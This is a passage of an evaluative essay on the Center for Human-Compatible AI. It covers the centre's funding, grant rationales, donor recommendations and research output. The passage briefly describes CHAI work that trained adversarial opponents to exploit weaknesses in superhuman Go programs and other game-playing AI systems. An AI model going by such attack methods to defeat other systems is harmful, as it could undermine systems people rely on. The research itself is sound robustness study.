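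Its staff were studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. This is fairly weak evidence on its own, because failed efforts may have paid for centres just as often. They favoured Russell in particular because they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks that worried them, and because they thought he communicated well.

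Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50 per cent chance that two years later CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Outsiders can partly check this forecast. Both parts had to come true, so Open Philanthropy must have thought each was at least 50 per cent likely. If it considered them equally likely and unrelated, it would have put each at about 71 per cent.

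CHAI probably missed the spending target, though not by much. At the end of 2018 it had a budget of around $3 million for 2019, but it spent only $2 million. It probably spent no more than that in 2018, when it had only just hired its first research scientist. If the 2018 total was close to the target, counting what BERI spent on the centre's behalf might mean that CHAI met it.

The reputation half seems easier to meet, since it required only one adviser's good opinion, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted several CHAI papers by the end of 2018. But both halves had to come true, so the forecast probably failed. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a score. Even a correct forecast would have shown only that CHAI had grown and that people respected it, not that its research made AI safer.

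### A sceptical supporter

The EA Forum total of just over $120,000 from EA Funds consists of two Long-Term Future Fund grants, $75,000 and $48,000, both for research engineers. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager, explained the larger grant in the fund's *September 2020* (2020) report.

Habryka thought CHAI had hosted several people who did very good work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. He singled out Rohin Shah, a doctoral student who had started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of new research, and who in Habryka's view made up "a large fraction of the impact of CHAI". Most of Shah's contribution had come from explaining other people's research and drawing newcomers into the field. Shah was about to leave, and Habryka did not see the rest of CHAI doing that work.

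Habryka also doubted the value of safety research that tries too hard to fit into mainstream machine learning. Several authors had told him they had to cut their papers' most important contributions to alignment to pass peer review. Some also had to add simulations with predictable results, which made the papers more complicated and hid the general argument. Habryka did not say how many of these authors were at CHAI, and he thought most of his fellow managers did not share his scepticism.

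Russell wrote that same month that CHAI deliberately aimed most of its papers at the most selective mainstream conferences, because safety ideas are useless if the people building AI ignore them. He believed the papers had helped make safety respectable. The two positions are partly compatible, since a paper can lose its best argument in review and still persuade other researchers to take safety seriously. Whether publishing there is worthwhile depends on how much gets cut, and neither man gave figures for that.

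Habryka supported the grant anyway. He thought CHAI had probably helped Shah do his work and might do the same for others, and he valued Andrew Critch's thinking. Students had also reported that earlier engineers made their research substantially better. Habryka was less hopeful that money would lead Russell to do more research, and thought it might even lead him to do less, because running an organisation takes time. He saw about a 20 per cent chance that he would change his mind about the value of similar grants.

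### Engineers for CHAI's students

The second grant went through BERI and supported two engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, who were already working with CHAI. Evan Hubinger, a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, argued for the grant in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report. He had "a very high opinion of CHAI's ability to produce good alignment researchers", and named Shah, Adam Gleave, Daniel Filan and Michael Dennis as examples. He said it would be a waste for such people to spend much of their time on routine programming.

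Hubinger's main worry was that a bad engineer can be worse than none, because poor code in a shared program can slow down everybody who builds on it later. He thought the risk was smaller here because the two engineers would work mostly on their own and already had a track record at CHAI.

Some of the evidence for that record came from Gleave, who was a doctoral student at CHAI and a permanent manager of the fund. He took no part in the vote or the final discussion on either grant, but the fund's managers asked him about the engineers early in the second evaluation, and he seems to have told them that the pair's work was quite helpful. He was in a good position to judge it because Wild had co-written a paper with him on how to defeat game-playing AI systems. A Steven H. Wang later co-wrote another paper with him. But Gleave was also one of the people the engineers might help, so he had an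 interest in the decision.

In the same report, Gleave explained a grant to David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge. He thought no university laboratory except CHAI yet had enough technical safety researchers to form "a critical mass". His praise deserves some discount because he was a CHAI student, but he was arguing that donors should fund CHAI's potential competitors. He estimated that students from a safety-focused laboratory save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend reading the literature and working out their views after graduating. If that is right, CHAI's training had some value even for students who would have gone into safety research anyway.

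A pseudonymous reviewer who surveyed AI safety groups for donors each year was also broadly favourable. The reviewer thought CHAI dealt with academic researchers better than many other safety groups did, but that some of its work had little to do with threats to humanity's survival. One example was a 2018 paper on how people can reconstruct an AI model from the explanations it gives for its outputs. The paper's stated purpose, making AI systems accountable, did not seem very important to the reviewer, but the reviewer suggested that the same method might help machines learn human values from fewer questions.

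The reviewer was harder on a 2021 essay by Critch, whose work at CHAI was funded by Tallinn. Critch argued that competition could push AI companies towards disaster even if each of their systems did what its owner wanted. The reviewer objected that fierce competition between firms usually benefits their customers, and that a firm with no profit to spare could not afford to defend itself against the rest of humanity. The objection is reasonable, although competition can also lead firms to neglect harms to people who aren't their customers.

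### Founders Pledge's recommendation

CHAI (2019) announced in June that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving and passes on their gifts, had recommended the centre to donors. The recommendation came from a report by John Halstead on safeguarding the future. Leo (2022), in an edit to the EA Forum's entry on CHAI, dated the report to January 2019 and its last update to December 2020.

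In *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Founders Pledge praised the centre's research, its training of new researchers and its influence on policy, and argued that CHAI could give a controversial subject academic legitimacy. But the first reason it listed was that Open Philanthropy recommended CHAI. It also deferred to Daniel Dewey on whether the centre was helping the field to grow, citing Open Philanthropy's 2017 suggestions for donors, where Dewey said there was "some evidence" that it was. Founders Pledge disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it several unrelated grants.

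The recommendation is therefore only partly independent of CHAI's main funder. Giving What We Can's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI)* says the charity used to recommend the centre because Founders Pledge had evaluated it, and lists Open Philanthropy's funding as a further good sign. A donor who saw all three organisations backing CHAI could easily have assumed that each had investigated it separately.

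Founders Pledge also overstated one result, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which it counted among CHAI's most significant achievements. The result is a mathematical version of the centre's main idea, a game in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Founders Pledge wrote of a proof that such systems are "necessarily deferential to humans". Russell himself claimed only that the machines are provably beneficial under some conditions and that he had a partial solution to the off-switch problem.

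Giving What We Can no longer recommends CHAI because it decided to rely only on evaluators it had investigated itself, not because it changed its mind about the centre's work. Founders Pledge also left CHAI out of *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, which lists four organisations, including FAR AI, the research company that Gleave joined after his doctorate. Founders Pledge did not explain the omission there, and it was still evaluating other groups at the time.

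### CHAI's own reports

In 2020 Russell listed four former students who had found influential jobs. Dorsa Sadigh was a professor at Stanford, Jaime Fisac had just become one at Princeton, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell was due to start at MIT in 2021. Shah was going to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. As far as Russell knew, Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty post at a major university after giving a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI. One of Open Philanthropy's hopes in 2016 was that universities would come to treat safety as a normal research subject, and his appointment is good evidence that this was happening.

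CHAI's growing annual workshop had 90 participants in 2019, the last year before it moved online. Founders Pledge put the cost of the in-person workshop at about $1,000 per person, so the 2019 workshop probably cost around $90,000, or 4 to 5 per cent of CHAI's spending that year.

Russell also reported that a little over half of the 2020 participants had made significant changes to their work because of the workshop. This is more informative than attendance but hard to interpret. He did not say how many people answered the question or what counted as significant. Past participants recommend whom to invite, so many attendees were probably already interested in safety.

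In the report for May 2022 to April 2023, Russell counted four completed doctorates in addition to the 32 papers by student researchers. Gleave went to FAR AI, Dennis to DeepMind and Andrea Bajcsy to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon, while Paria Rashidinejad stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc. Over 200 people attended the June 2023 workshop, which was the largest so far and this time took place in person.

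The best-known research result of that year was a way to beat Go programs that play far better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in a strong program instead of playing good Go, and it won with a strategy that Russell called silly and that no human would fall for. The result supports one of CHAI's main arguments, that a system can do extremely well in ordinary tests but fail badly when somebody looks for its flaws. It grew out of earlier work at the centre, where Gleave, Dennis and Russell had used the same approach on simpler games in their paper with Wild.

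Paper counts are less useful than this kind of example. Dividing the $1.75 million CHAI planned to spend in 2022 by 32 papers gives about $55,000 each, but the money also paid for teaching, events and policy work, and other funders supported some of the authors. The Go paper has eleven authors. It also appears twice in Russell's list of publications, as a preprint and as a conference paper, so counting the entries would overstate the total.

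### What the grants changed

Some of the successes credited to CHAI began before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues released their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in June 2016, two months before the award. Fisac became interested in CHAI's ideas through a course Russell taught that spring. The grants cannot have caused either of these, though they may have paid for much of what followed.

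Shah is a better example of what the centre added. He switched from studying programming languages to AI safety, and he joined CHAI in autumn 2017. Without a centre to join, he might have stayed in his old field or taken longer to leave it. Berkeley's admissions committee for AI students, which included several CHAI investigators, also noticed more applicants mentioning the centre. That suggests CHAI attracted people to Berkeley, though some might otherwise have studied safety elsewhere.

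It is also unclear how much of the students' support came from CHAI. Founders Pledge wrote that the centre was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21. Even if CHAI had spent its entire 2020 budget on 25 students, each would have received $66,000, with nothing left for its five staff. Many of the students presumably had fellowships or other grants, and those funders could claim credit for the same papers and graduates.

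Gleave discussed this problem when he explained the LTFF's grants to doctoral students at other universities. He thought most talented researchers could find money for a doctorate somewhere, so the fund's grants had usually helped people start sooner without changing what they did in the long run. Besides a stipend, CHAI offered supervisors and colleagues who worked on safety, so its effect on a student's career was probably larger. A better estimate would require finding out how many of the applicants and would-be interns whom CHAI narrowly turned down went into safety research anyway.
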